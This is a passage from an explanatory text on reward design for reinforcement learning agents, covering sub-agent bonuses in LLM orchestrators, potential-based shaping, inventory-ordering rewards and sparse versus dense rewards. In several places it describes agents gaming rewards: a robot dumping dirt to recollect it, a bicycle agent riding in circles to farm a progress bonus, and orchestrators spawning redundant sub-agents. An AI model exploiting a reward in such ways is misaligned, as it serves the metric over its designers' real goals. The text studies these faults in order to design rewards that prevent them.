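The Kimi Team also limited the time each attempt could take, which they measured in critical steps. An attempt consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of sub-agents. The stage lasts as long as its slowest sub-agent:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

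Here $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number sub-agent $i$ takes. For example, a task might require reading 12 documents, at one step each.

| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps | Total divided by critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads all 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Four sub-agents read 3 each | 4 | 13 | 3.25 |
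| One sub-agent reads 9, three read 1 each | 10 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Four read 3 each, and 20 more reread the same pages, 3 each | 4 | 73 | 18.25 |

Limiting critical steps encourages the orchestrator to divide work evenly, because a badly balanced plan takes almost as long as working alone. But the last plan scores as well as the second despite using more than five times as many steps in total, because extra sub-agents don't add to the critical-step count as long as they finish before the slowest one. When the bonuses reach zero, the reward no longer encourages the orchestrator to start these extra sub-agents, but neither the task term nor the step limit discourages it from continuing to do so.

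With sub-agents, Kimi K2.5's score rose from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, and from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch, which requires collecting many separate facts. It also needed at most a third of the time to reach a given WideSearch score, and sometimes less than a quarter. Part of the BrowseComp gain probably comes from keeping each agent's working memory short, because a single agent that discarded its accumulated history when it grew too long scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the score with sub-agents.

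These comparisons measure the value of sub-agents, not of the bonuses, because the Kimi Team reports no version trained without the bonuses. The team does report that the amount of parallel work kept rising during training as the bonuses shrank, which suggests that delegation had become worthwhile apart from the bonuses. However, the step limit also encouraged delegation, since the team chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within it.

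*SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators and measured the amount of parallel work separately from the time it saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes such gaps between parallel work and time saved to waiting and repeated work. The result doesn't show that Kimi's bonuses affected either the number of sub-agents or the time saved, because the two models differ in many other ways.

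An agent that starts sub-agents must also decide when to stop. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 papers, benchmarks and systems and found none that explicitly used reinforcement learning to train this decision.

### Training on the outcome alone

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a research system with no bonus for delegating and no penalty for using time or tokens. The team of agents receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They measured critical steps but didn't include them in the reward.

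They call their method LEAD-RL. One model plays both the main agent and its sub-agents, and training updates it in both roles. This raises the problem that the Kimi Team avoided by leaving the sub-agents unchanged, namely that a team can succeed despite a misleading report or fail despite a good one. During training, another language model therefore labels each sub-agent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful. If $A$ is the team's score relative to other attempts at the same question, the sub-agent's score is based on

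$$g = \begin{cases}\max(A, 0) & \text{helpful report}\\ A & \text{neutral report}\\ \min(A, 0) & \text{harmful report}\end{cases}$$

A helpful report scores zero instead of a negative number if the team fails, and a harmful report scores zero instead of a positive number if the team succeeds. The labels never add reward. The method also divides the sub-agents' scores by the number of sub-agents that contribute to training, so a larger team doesn't automatically have more influence on training.

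Wu and colleagues compared four versions of the same model on BrowseComp. Three were trained with reinforcement learning, all starting from the fine-tuned model in the top row and using the same training data.

| | Correct answers | Critical steps per question | Total steps divided by critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 72.5% | 403 | 1.35 |
| Trained main agent, unchanged sub-agents | 70.4% | 422 | 1.42 |
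| Trained both, same score for all | 71.0% | 323 | 1.39 |
| LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 |

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so differences of one or two percentage points could be due to chance. Critical steps fell much more, by 39% from the fine-tuned model to LEAD-RL. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reliable reports reduced the need for follow-up searches, but they did not test this directly. The version in the second row also rewarded the outcome and became slightly slower, so rewarding the outcome was not enough by itself.

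That version is also the closest to Kimi's training without the bonuses, and it didn't fall into serial collapse. Its ratio of total to critical steps rose slightly. But the model already delegated before this training began, so it needed less encouragement from a bonus. An orchestrator that starts out working alone might still need one.

| | Kimi K2.5 | LEAD-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's reward | Quality of the result, plus two bonuses that fall to zero | Correct final answer |
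| Parameters (active at a time) | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | 124 billion (5.1 billion) |
| BrowseComp without sub-agents | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| BrowseComp with sub-agents | 78.4% | 73.5% |
| Reported speed-up | 3 to 4.5 times, in running time on WideSearch | 1.71 times, in steps on BrowseComp |

Kimi K2.5 has the higher final score and gains more from sub-agents, but it is a far larger model and ran with different software. The speed-ups are not comparable either. Kimi's compares two systems reaching the same score, while LEAD-RL's compares a system's steps with the same steps taken one after another. Pointless sub-agents can inflate LEAD-RL's measure, as in the case of the 12 documents. We therefore can't tell from these results which reward is better. A fair test would train the same model once with the bonuses and once without.

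### Repairing an activity bonus

A designer can tie the bonus to a verified need. The vacuum cleaner would then earn reward only for dirt it had not dumped itself, and a language model only for a search whose results it needed for the answer. For the depot, this changes the bonus from $b\,a$ to $b\min(a,d)$, which simply increases the task reward for each seal the mechanics fit.

The check has to be accurate enough to make faking a need unprofitable. Dumping a unit of dirt and collecting it costs the robot 0.2 and earns a bonus of 1, so the check must catch at least 80% of the dumped dirt. Checking whether a sub-agent finished its task is a weak test of usefulness. Even after LEAD-RL training, about 59% of the reports were neutral, and a bonus for finishing would reward many of those. The LEAD-RL labels measure usefulness more directly, but the model that assigns them needs the correct answer,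 which is usually available only in training.

When verification is too difficult, the designer can cap the bonus, which limits the damage without removing the incentive. If the robot can earn the bonus for up to five units per shift and finds only three units of real dirt, it will dump and collect two more. For a language model that earns 1 for a correct answer, a cap of 0.05 on the total bonus means the best policy never gives up more than 5 percentage points of accuracy to collect it. But under GRPO, even a capped bonus can teach the model to make pointless calls when all its answers are correct.

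Removing the bonus during training works best when the bonus is only there to make the agent try something, as in Kimi's case. The agent then needs enough further training to drop habits that no longer earn reward, and a penalty for those habits. ProActor, the conversation assistant from the previous section, combined removing the bonus with a penalty in the last third of its training. For the orchestrator with 20 redundant sub-agents, a penalty of 0.001 per sub-agent would reduce the wasteful plan's reward by 0.02 relative to the plan with four.

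## Shaping rewards that leave the best plan unchanged

A designer can keep a learning bonus in place permanently if the agent loses the same amount whenever it undoes its progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned the bonus on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

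The same fault can appear on a straight road. Suppose a van is 3 kilometres from a customer. Each kilometre costs 1, and the delivery earns 20 and ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each kilometre driven towards the customer. Driving one kilometre forward and one back now costs 2 and earns 3, so each round trip adds 1 to the total reward.

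The fix is to score each remaining distance $d$ as $-3d$ and reward the agent for the change in score. The agent still earns 3 for each kilometre forward, but it now loses 3 for each kilometre back.

| Trip | True reward | With the progress bonus | With the change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the customer | 17 | 26 | 26 |
| One detour first | 15 | 27 | 24 |
| Ten detours first | −3 | 36 | 6 |

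The last column is always 9 above the true reward, so it ranks the trips correctly.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this repair works in general. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a score, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

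Over a path of $T$ steps, the added rewards sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The terms for the states between the first and the last cancel. For example, the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. If the term for the final state is zero, shaping lowers the return of every path by $\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. The average return of every policy falls by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. The gaps between policies also stay the same, so, as the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) point out, a policy that is nearly optimal under one reward is nearly optimal under the other.

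Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best plan unchanged when the designer knows nothing about the task. Suppose an added reward gives 1 more on one route between two places than on another. In a task where the second route is better by 0.5 without the added reward, the added reward makes the agent choose the first route instead.

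The converse is about shaping that is guaranteed to be harmless in every task, so shaping that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in a particular task. Suppose the designer fines the van 5 for each kilometre driven backwards and gives no bonus for going forward. This fine isn't potential-based, but the best trip never goes backwards, so it remains the best. The original proof of the converse relies on an assumption about which transitions are possible, and later work has weakened that assumption. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

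### Where the episode ends

In an endless task with discounting, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise the agent keeps part of the bonus, in an amount that depends on where it stops.

Suppose the delivery earns only 2 and the van may decline the job for a reward of zero. Driving 3 kilometres to earn 2 gives a total of −1, so the van should decline. The designer then uses the potential $9 - 3d$, which is 0 at the garage and 9 at the customer's door. If the potential at the door stays at 9, the delivery is worth −1 + 9 = 8, so the van accepts the job. If the designer sets the potential at the door to zero, the last kilometre takes the van from a potential of 6 to 0. That loss cancels the two bonuses of 3 earned on the way, and the delivery is again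 worth −1.

Klassen does give the goal a potential of 9 in a similar example. This doesn't change which policy is best there, because rewards aren't discounted and every run ends at the same goal, so the same 9 is added to every policy's total reward.

A time limit also ends the episode, and Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the potential has to be zero there too. They also show that a constant reward on every step is equivalent to a constant potential, which is $k/(1-\gamma)$ for a penalty of $k$ per step. This explains why such a penalty leaves the best plan unchanged in an endless task but creates a hidden bonus for finishing in a task that can end. With $k = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the potential is 5, so proper shaping would subtract 5 on the last move, while an ordinary step penalty subtracts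 only 0.5.

### Which resource charges pass the test

A designer can test a charge by comparing its total across plans that start in the same state. If the totals can differ, the charge can change which plan is best. The table shows this test for one week at the depot, without discounting.

| Charge | Total for the week | Always keeps the best plan? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per day, whether or not the van goes out | 5 | Yes |
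| Deposit of 2 per seal loaded, refunded when the seal leaves the van | 0 | Yes |
| 4 per trip | 4 times the number of trips | No |
| 1 per seal in the bin | The number of wasted seals | No |

Penalising only some actions generally changes the best plan, because the agent can reduce its total penalty by acting differently. This is appropriate when the penalty represents a real expense, such as a van trip, but it is a fault when the penalty is only meant to help the agent learn, like the first section's small penalty for unusually large loads.

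When future rewards are discounted, a later refund of a penalty has to include interest. Inventory theorists used this kind of calculation well before 1999. *Reward Shaping* traces the theorem to Evan Porteus, who published a similar result in 1975 as the "transformation method". The method lets a planner move a cost from one period to another without changing which orders are best.

QuantEcon's firm, for example, pays 0.2 for each item it orders, plus 0.8 per order, and earns 1 for each item it sells. The next morning's stock equals today's stock plus the order minus the sales. Giving each item in stock a potential of 0.2 moves the purchase price from the day of the order to the day of the sale, and the firm pays interest in between. It now earns 0.8 per sale and pays 0.2 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.004 for each item in the next morning's stock, and it still pays 0.8 per order. The best orders are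 the same in both versions, but a firm starting with ten items is worth 2 less in the second because it has not yet paid for them.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For a learner that keeps a table of estimated values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the table's starting values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared one such learner that receives the shaping reward with another that instead adds each state's potential to its starting values for that state.

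Suppose the van drives from 3 kilometres away to 2, and each learner moves its estimate halfway towards the new information. The first learner, whose estimates start at zero, receives −1 + 3 = 2, so its estimate rises by 1, from 0 to 1. The second learner's estimates start at −9 for a distance of 3 kilometres and −6 for a distance of 2. It receives −1, so the new information is −1 − 6 = −7, and its estimate also rises by 1, from −9 to −8. Wiewiora proved by induction that the changes stay equal throughout training if the learners have the same experiences. The learners also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between the values of actions in the same state, as they do in almost all common methods.

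A designer whose learner uses a table can therefore skip the shaping and write the potentials into the table. This is harder with a neural network, which computes its estimates from adjustable weights, so shaping remains useful there. The equivalence also means that a poor potential can slow learning badly. If the starting values are too low, the time a learner needs to find a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the size of the task. The theorem protects the best plan but does not guarantee that the agent finds it soon. (How different rewards affect learning speed is a larger subject.)

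### Advice on ordering perishable stock

Perishable stock is hard to manage because the best order size depends on the age of the units as well as their number. De Moor, Gijsbrechts and Boute (2022), in *Reward shaping to improve the performance of deep reinforcement learning*, trained neural networks to order such goods and used shaping to guide the training with simpler ordering rules, which they call teachers.

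In the main tests, goods lasted two periods and demand averaged 4 units per period. A lost sale cost 5, a unit ordered cost 3, a unit left over cost 1, and an expired unit cost 7 or 10. The researchers created eight settings by varying the cost of expiry, the delivery time, and whether customers took the oldest or the newest units first.

The first teacher was the base-stock rule, which orders up to a fixed target and ignores the age of the stock. The second, BSP-low-EW, was the best simple rule known at the time. It adjusts the target to the amount in stock and adds the number of units expected to expire before the delivery arrives.

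If the teacher would order $a^\dagger$ and the network orders $a$, the potential is

$$\Phi(s,a) = -50\,|a^\dagger - a|$$

The shaping reward is the current potential minus 1/γ times the previous one, with γ set to 0.99. If the teacher would order 5 units and the network orders 7, the network loses 100. If it follows the teacher in the next period, it gets back 100/0.99, or about 101, which after discounting is worth exactly the 100 it lost. Ignoring the advice therefore brings no net shaping penalty in the long run, but the immediate loss of 100 is large compared with a shortage cost of 5.

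The 1999 proof doesn't cover this version, because the potential depends on the action as well as the state. A similar guarantee exists for a fixed policy, but a network's policy keeps changing during training. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether shaping preserved the best plan here.

De Moor and colleagues trained 50 networks per method in each setting and kept the best. With BSP-low-EW as teacher, the shaped networks had clearly lower costs than the unshaped ones, and in four of the eight settings they also beat the teacher. The best unshaped networks usually beat the base-stock teacher already, and the best networks shaped with that teacher did no better than them. Shaping still saved computing time, because the networks needed fewer training episodes to reach the same cost. The average training run also ended with lower and less variable costs. For goods that lasted three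 to five periods, shaping with either teacher gave better results than unshaped training, but the shaped networks seldom beat BSP-low-EW.

De Moor and colleagues interpret the networks' wins over the teacher as a hint that shaping leaves the best plan unchanged. This is weak evidence, because a network can beat an imperfect teacher and still miss the best plan. The wins do show that the networks learned to do more than imitate the teacher.

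### DeepStock's built-in ordering rule

A designer can also build the advice into the way the agent acts and leave the reward alone. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, did this for Tmall, an online shopping platform run by Alibaba. Their network outputs a target level instead of an order, and the program then orders

$$\max(\text{target} - \text{total stock},\ 0)$$

where total stock includes deliveries on the way. Even an untrained network then tends to order less when stock is high. A second rule calculates the target as a weighted sum of past and forecast demand, and the network chooses the weights.

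The first rule doesn't exclude any plan. The network receives the stock level as input, so it can produce any order by setting its target to the total stock plus that order. Like potential-based shaping, the method guides the agent early in training without removing the best plan.

Xie and colleagues contrast their approach with methods that add penalties to the training objective. In one such method, Maggiar and colleagues penalise a policy for breaking patterns that theorists have proved the best policy follows. This penalty isn't potential-based, but the best policy never incurs it, so adding it doesn't change which policy is best.

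The built-in rule mainly helps by reducing tuning, the search for training settings such as the size of each update. Xie and colleagues tested the base-stock rule with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and PPO, and with a differentiable simulator, which calculates directly how a small change in the policy would affect the total simulated cost. The table shows how far costs were above the optimum, without the rule and then with it.

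| | Independent demand, 20 sales histories | Correlated demand, 20 histories | Correlated demand, 10 histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 8.9% → 7.9% | 12.7% → 7.5% | 15.1% → 8.3% |
| PPO | 5.0% → 3.4% | 19.4% → 10.7% | 16.8% → 10.9% |
| Differentiable simulator | 44.6% → 26.4% | 7.1% → 6.6% | 9.5% → 9.7% |

The rule helped in eight of the nine cases. For the problem in the first column, it reduced the number of combinations of settings PPO needed to overtake the simulator method from 32 to 7. For DDPG, the number fell from 17 to 11.

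Tuning matters more at Alibaba's scale, where each trial took about 24 hours. After ten trials per version, Xie and colleagues tested DDPG on past sales of 5,000 products. With neither rule, the share of days out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher than with both, and stock stayed in the warehouse about six days longer. The gap might be smaller after more trials.

Alibaba first tried the system in July 2024 on a tenth of its imported products. Compared with the other imports, average time in stock fell by 9.5 days and the stockout rate by 0.83%. But the company had picked products with serious stock problems, so these figures probably overstate the usual benefit. In April 2025 it extended the system to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones, and simulated what the old methods would have done that month. Time in stock was one day shorter than in the simulation for imports and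 two days shorter for domestic products, with no noticeable change in stockouts. Alibaba estimates that this reduced its stock by 350 million yuan, or 7%, and saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs. By October 2025, the system controlled all of the more than one million product-warehouse combinations that Alibaba manages on Tmall.

The deployment also introduced larger networks and more detailed data, so only the earlier tests isolate the effect of the ordering rules. Xie and colleagues did not compare their method with shaping on the same problem. De Moor's method needs a teacher that already orders well, while DeepStock needs only the form of a good rule and learns the target level itself.

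### Choosing and scaling the potential

The ideal potential of a state is its value under the best policy. The best action then has an average shaped reward of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. A designer who knew these values would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. For a grid in which a move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of moves the agent still needs.

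Even the ideal potential can fail if it doesn't suit the learner's starting values. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a 25-by-25 grid. A learner whose values started at zero found a good route quickly, but learners whose values started at 1 or −1 had not settled on one after 100,000 steps. When values start at 1, every untried action looks better than the best action, so the learner has to try them all. When they start at −1, almost any action looks better once tried, so the learner may keep repeating a poor one.

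The scale of the potentials matters too. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, and all other rewards and starting value estimates are zero. With shaping, the last move earns 1 minus the potential of the square before the goal. If that potential is 3, reaching the goal at first looks like a loss of 2. Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend keeping all potentials between 0 and 1 in this case.

Discounting can also make the shaping reward for a small improvement negative. With γ = 0.99, a move from a potential of 500 to 501 earns 0.99 × 501 − 500 = −4.01. An improvement from 500 earns a positive reward only if it is larger than about 5. One remedy is a potential that grows exponentially, so that each step towards the goal raises it by the same percentage. At this discount factor, every such step earns a positive reward if that percentage is more than about 1%.

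Müller and Kudenko offset a penalty on every step by shifting all the non-final potentials by a constant. With a penalty of 1, starting values of zero and γ = 0.95, the shift is −20. On a grid with this penalty, only the matching shift led to the best route within the training budget, and only in some runs. Because final states keep a potential of zero, the shift also adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode anywhere, even at the 250-step time limit. Some runs got stuck returning to a square where time had once run out. The shift worked more reliably in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

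Potential-based shaping may be most useful for making rewards easier to tune. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They added rewards for staying upright, keeping the body at a height of 0.60 metres and moving the legs symmetrically. One version gave these rewards directly at every step, and another rewarded only changes in them. The second version learned only slightly faster, but its performance changed far less than the first's when the researchers varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their tuned values. With large direct rewards, the robot concentrated on its posture and ran less well. At the tuned weights, its average height was 0.596 metres with direct rewards and 0.639 metres with rewards for changes, so the direct rewards held it closer to the height the designers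 had guessed was right.

Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping term because including it made training unstable, so the theorem no longer strictly applies. Each step then adds an extra reward of $(1-\gamma)\Phi$, the same kind that motivates an agent rewarded for reducing its drive. At their discount factor of 0.99, this extra reward is only 1% of the potential. Even with ten times the tuned weight, it is only 10% of the potential at the tuned weight, which helps explain why the weights mattered so little.

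## Frequent and rare reward signals in learning

Two rewards can have the same best plan, yet an agent can take much longer to learn it from one than from the other. Suppose a robot has to find the exit of an unfamiliar building. Its designer could give it a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing before that, or a penalty of 1 for every step until it gets there. With a discount factor below 1, both make the shortest route best. The first is a sparse reward, because the robot receives it only on success, and the second is a dense reward, because the robot receives it at every step.

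### Reaching the goal for the first time

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied how these choices affect Q-learning, the table-based method that QuantEcon's stock manager used. They asked how many steps a learner needs to reach the goal for the first time in a world where each action always has the same result. Their learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, and all estimates start at zero.

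Suppose only the goal gives a reward and all value estimates start at zero. Until the learner first reaches the goal, each step earns zero and leads to a state whose estimates are zero, so no estimate changes. The learner has no record of what it has tried and wanders at random. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, recounts Steven Whitehead's 1991 proof that reaching the goal this way can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states. With a penalty of 1 per step, the number of steps grows at most with the cube of the number of states.

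A corridor of four squares shows why. The learner starts on square 1, where it can only go right, and the goal is square 4. On squares 2 and 3 it can go either way, and in the worst case it goes left whenever its estimates for the two moves are equal. After each move, the learner sets its estimate for that move to −1 plus the best estimate on the square it has reached.

| Step | Square | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Move | New estimate for that move |
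|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 0 | right | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | left | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | | −1 | right | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 | right | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | left | −2 |
| 6 | 2 | −2 | −1 | right | −1 |
| 7 | 3 | −2 | 0 | right | −1 |

At steps 4 and 7 the learner goes right because it has already tried going left, and the charge has made that move look worse. With a reward only at the goal and the same rule of going left on ties, it would move back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever. If it broke ties at random, it would need nine steps on average to reach the goal.

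The table also shows why the limit is cubic. When the learner reaches the goal, it has taken seven steps and its five estimates add up to −7. The total at the goal always equals minus the number of steps taken, as long as no move leaves the learner where it was. Each step changes the total by −1 plus the difference in value between the new square and the old one, and those differences cancel along the route, as potentials do in potential-based shaping. An estimate never falls below minus the true number of steps to the goal on a route that starts with that move. With $n$ states and at most $n$ different moves from each, the table has at most $n^2$ entries, none lower than $-n$, so the learner takes at most $n^3$ steps.

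Wandering at random is tolerable in a plain corridor but very slow when wrong turns lead back to the start. If there are 20 squares before the goal and a wrong turn on any square after the first has this effect, a random walk takes about 1.6 million steps on average. With the charge, the same argument gives a limit of 609 steps.

Koenig and Simmons showed in *Exploration with and without a Map* that no method that starts without knowledge of the building can improve on the cubic growth in the worst case. A learner that draws a map as it goes can still do much better in some buildings. In one of their examples, with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while a learner with a map needs at most 3,974.

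### What the starting estimates have to do with it

The penalty of 1 per step works only because the estimates start at zero, which is too optimistic. Koenig proved that a reward at the goal also works if the estimates start at 1, because every move again looks worse once the learner has tried it.

In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat compare the agent's starting value estimate with the reward it would collect if it never finished. If each step that doesn't reach the goal earns $r$, that reward is a discounted total of $r/(1-\gamma)$. As a general rule, the agent's behaviour early in training depends on whether the starting estimate is above or below this total. The table uses γ = 0.9 and a starting estimate of zero.

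| Reward per step | Value of never finishing | Early behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | Prefers moves it hasn't tried |
| 0 | 0 | Wanders at random |
| +0.1 | +1 | Prefers moves it has tried, and goes round in circles |

A small frequent reward can therefore be worse than no reward before the learner finds the goal. In a simulated maze of 20 by 20 squares, Matignon and colleagues found that a learner reached the goal sooner when its estimates started above the critical value. After some trials, however, it took longer routes than a learner that had begun by wandering, because it was still exploring. They recommend starting values only slightly above the critical one.

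They also warn against dense rewards based on rough measures of progress. A penalty equal to the squared distance to the goal, ignoring walls, drew their learner into dead ends near the goal. After a few trials, it got out only by making several random moves in a row.

### The action gap

A learner that has found the goal still has to tell the best action from others that are almost as good. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. If the gap is small, a small error in the estimated values can make the learner choose the wrong action.

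Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, calculated the gap for a corridor of 60 squares with γ = 0.95 and all rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1.

| Reward | Action gap |
|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.0024 |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 |
| Both | 0.0509 |

At the far end of the corridor, 59 moves from the goal, a wrong move wastes one step. Under the goal reward, the wasted step delays the reward, which lowers the discounted return by 0.95⁵⁹ − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.0024. Under the step penalty, it adds one more penalty of 1 at the end of the journey, which lowers the discounted return by 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. When both signals are used, the two losses add up.

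The charge produces a gap exactly 20 times as large because a charge of 1 per step is equivalent to a bonus of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 for finishing. A goal reward of 20 would produce the same gap, so the comparison depends on the limit that Sowerby and colleagues set on the size of rewards. But a larger goal reward would not help Koenig and Simmons's learner find the goal for the first time, because the learner's estimates would stay at zero until it got there.

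In Sowerby and colleagues' experiments, agents learned about equally fast with the charge and the combined reward, and more slowly with the goal reward. The researchers also tried about ten million random reward functions on the textbook grid with the good and bad exits. Only 5,000 produced the policy they wanted, and these differed widely in how fast Q-learning learned it. With the usual rewards (−0.04 per step, +1 and −1 at the exits), the learner preferred the right action on 83,666 of its first 100,000 steps. Rewards from an optimisation program (−0.0223, +0.6119 and −1) raised this to 88,364.

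### Rewards on the way to the goal

A designer can also make rewards more frequent by marking subgoals. Sowerby and colleagues put a subgoal on every third square of the corridor and reduced the penalty there from 1 to 0.7. The learner became slower than it was without subgoals, probably because stepping back and forth between a subgoal and its neighbour incurs an average penalty of 0.85 per step, compared with 0.9 for walking towards the goal. Stepping back and forth looks better until the learner has a good estimate of the distant goal's value.

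Learning was faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal. Giving every square its own reward could make learning faster still, but only if the rewards were carefully designed. Another reward function also gave every square a value, but it had an action gap near zero and performed much worse.

Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, turned the rising pattern into a rule that doesn't require a model of the task. The designer sorts states into tiers from worst to best and gives every state in tier $i$ the reward $r_i$, with

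$$r_1 < \frac{r_2}{1-\gamma} < \frac{r_3}{(1-\gamma)^2} < \dots < \frac{r_k}{(1-\gamma)^{k-1}} \le 0$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and four tiers, the rewards could be −111, −11, −1 and 0. Staying in a tier forever is then always worse than moving up, and falling to a lower tier is worse still. The rewards are never positive, partly so that a learner whose estimates start at zero will favour actions it hasn't tried.

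For tasks with a goal and hazards, the rule guarantees a Pareto-optimal policy. This means that no other policy is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit a hazard by every moment, while doing better on one of these at some moment. Ranking the rewards correctly doesn't guarantee this. Of 1,000 random sets of rewards for the textbook grid that ranked hazard below ordinary square below goal, 90.5% produced a policy that was not Pareto-optimal. In another example, from Zhou and colleagues, the reward is −0.9 per step, −1 for the hazard and 0 for the goal, so an agent can lose less reward by ending the task at the hazard than by continuing to the goal.

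At γ = 0.99, the guarantee requires the penalty for each tier to be more than 100 times the penalty for the tier above it, so the penalties become enormous in a task with many tiers.

### The MysteryPath collapse

A dense charge can also stop an agent from learning at all. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, August 2026) reports an experiment with MysteryPath, a grid crossed by an invisible path. The agent sees its own position and the goal. If it steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start. The path stays the same throughout an episode, which lasts at most 128 steps, and changes in the next one. A good agent therefore tries squares, remembers which were safe, and retraces them after each fall.

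The basic reward is 1 for reaching the goal. In one variant, the researchers also subtracted 1/128 for each step off the path. An agent that knew the path would never incur this penalty, so in that sense the penalty doesn't change the best plan. They trained six neural network designs, five with memory and one without, for 20 million steps each, and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

The five designs with memory reached the goal in 14% to 20% of test episodes without the penalty, but all six designs scored 0.00 with it. Under the penalty, the agents stopped falling entirely, but they moved randomly among known safe squares until time ran out and never reached the goal during training.

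Trying to reach the goal was a better plan than staying safe, even though an agent can't know a new path in advance and has to risk some falls. One design, GatedDeltaNet, later learned the task with penalties for falls with the help of an exploration bonus. By the end of training, it reached the goal 63% of the time, with about seven falls per episode. Its undiscounted return was about 0.63 − 7/128 = 0.58, compared with zero for staying safe.

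Malegaonkar and colleagues tried two exploration bonuses, which add reward for reaching something new. E3B rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode. NovelD rewards moves to less familiar observations, but only on the first visit in each episode. Both bonuses ended the collapse for the designs with memory. The table shows success rates for three of the designs, without a bonus and with E3B.

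| Reward | GRU | RetNet | GatedDeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.16 → 0.56 | 0.17 → 0.63 |
| Goal, minus 1/128 per step off the path | 0.00 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.55 | 0.00 → 0.58 |
| Goal, plus 0.1 per step of progress | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.67 → 0.65 |
| Goal, plus a tiny payment for revisiting squares | 0.03 → 0.18 | 0.07 → 0.55 | 0.02 → 0.62 |

With the NovelD bonus, RetNet reached 0.57 and GatedDeltaNet reached 0.59 on the charged task. The other designs with memory also recovered to roughly their earlier levels, which were low. The design without memory stayed at 0.01 or below. A bonus gets the agent to try new squares, but the agent still needs a good enough memory to use what it finds.

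GatedDeltaNet did equally well whether the bonus was larger or smaller than the penalty. Per step, E3B gave a bonus of about 2.6 times the penalty, and NovelD gave about 0.3 times. Perhaps a small bonus is enough because it also rewards new steps that turn out to be safe, while moving over familiar squares earns little or nothing.

The rewards in the last two rows were equally frequent but had opposite effects, so density doesn't explain the difference. The reward for progress raised success so much that adding E3B mostly did harm. Rewarding agents for returning to known squares caused a near-collapse, although the most an agent could collect that way was about 0.16, far less than the reward for reaching the goal. The agents went round in circles, as Matignon and colleagues predicted for small positive rewards.

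### When a charge helps and when it freezes the learner

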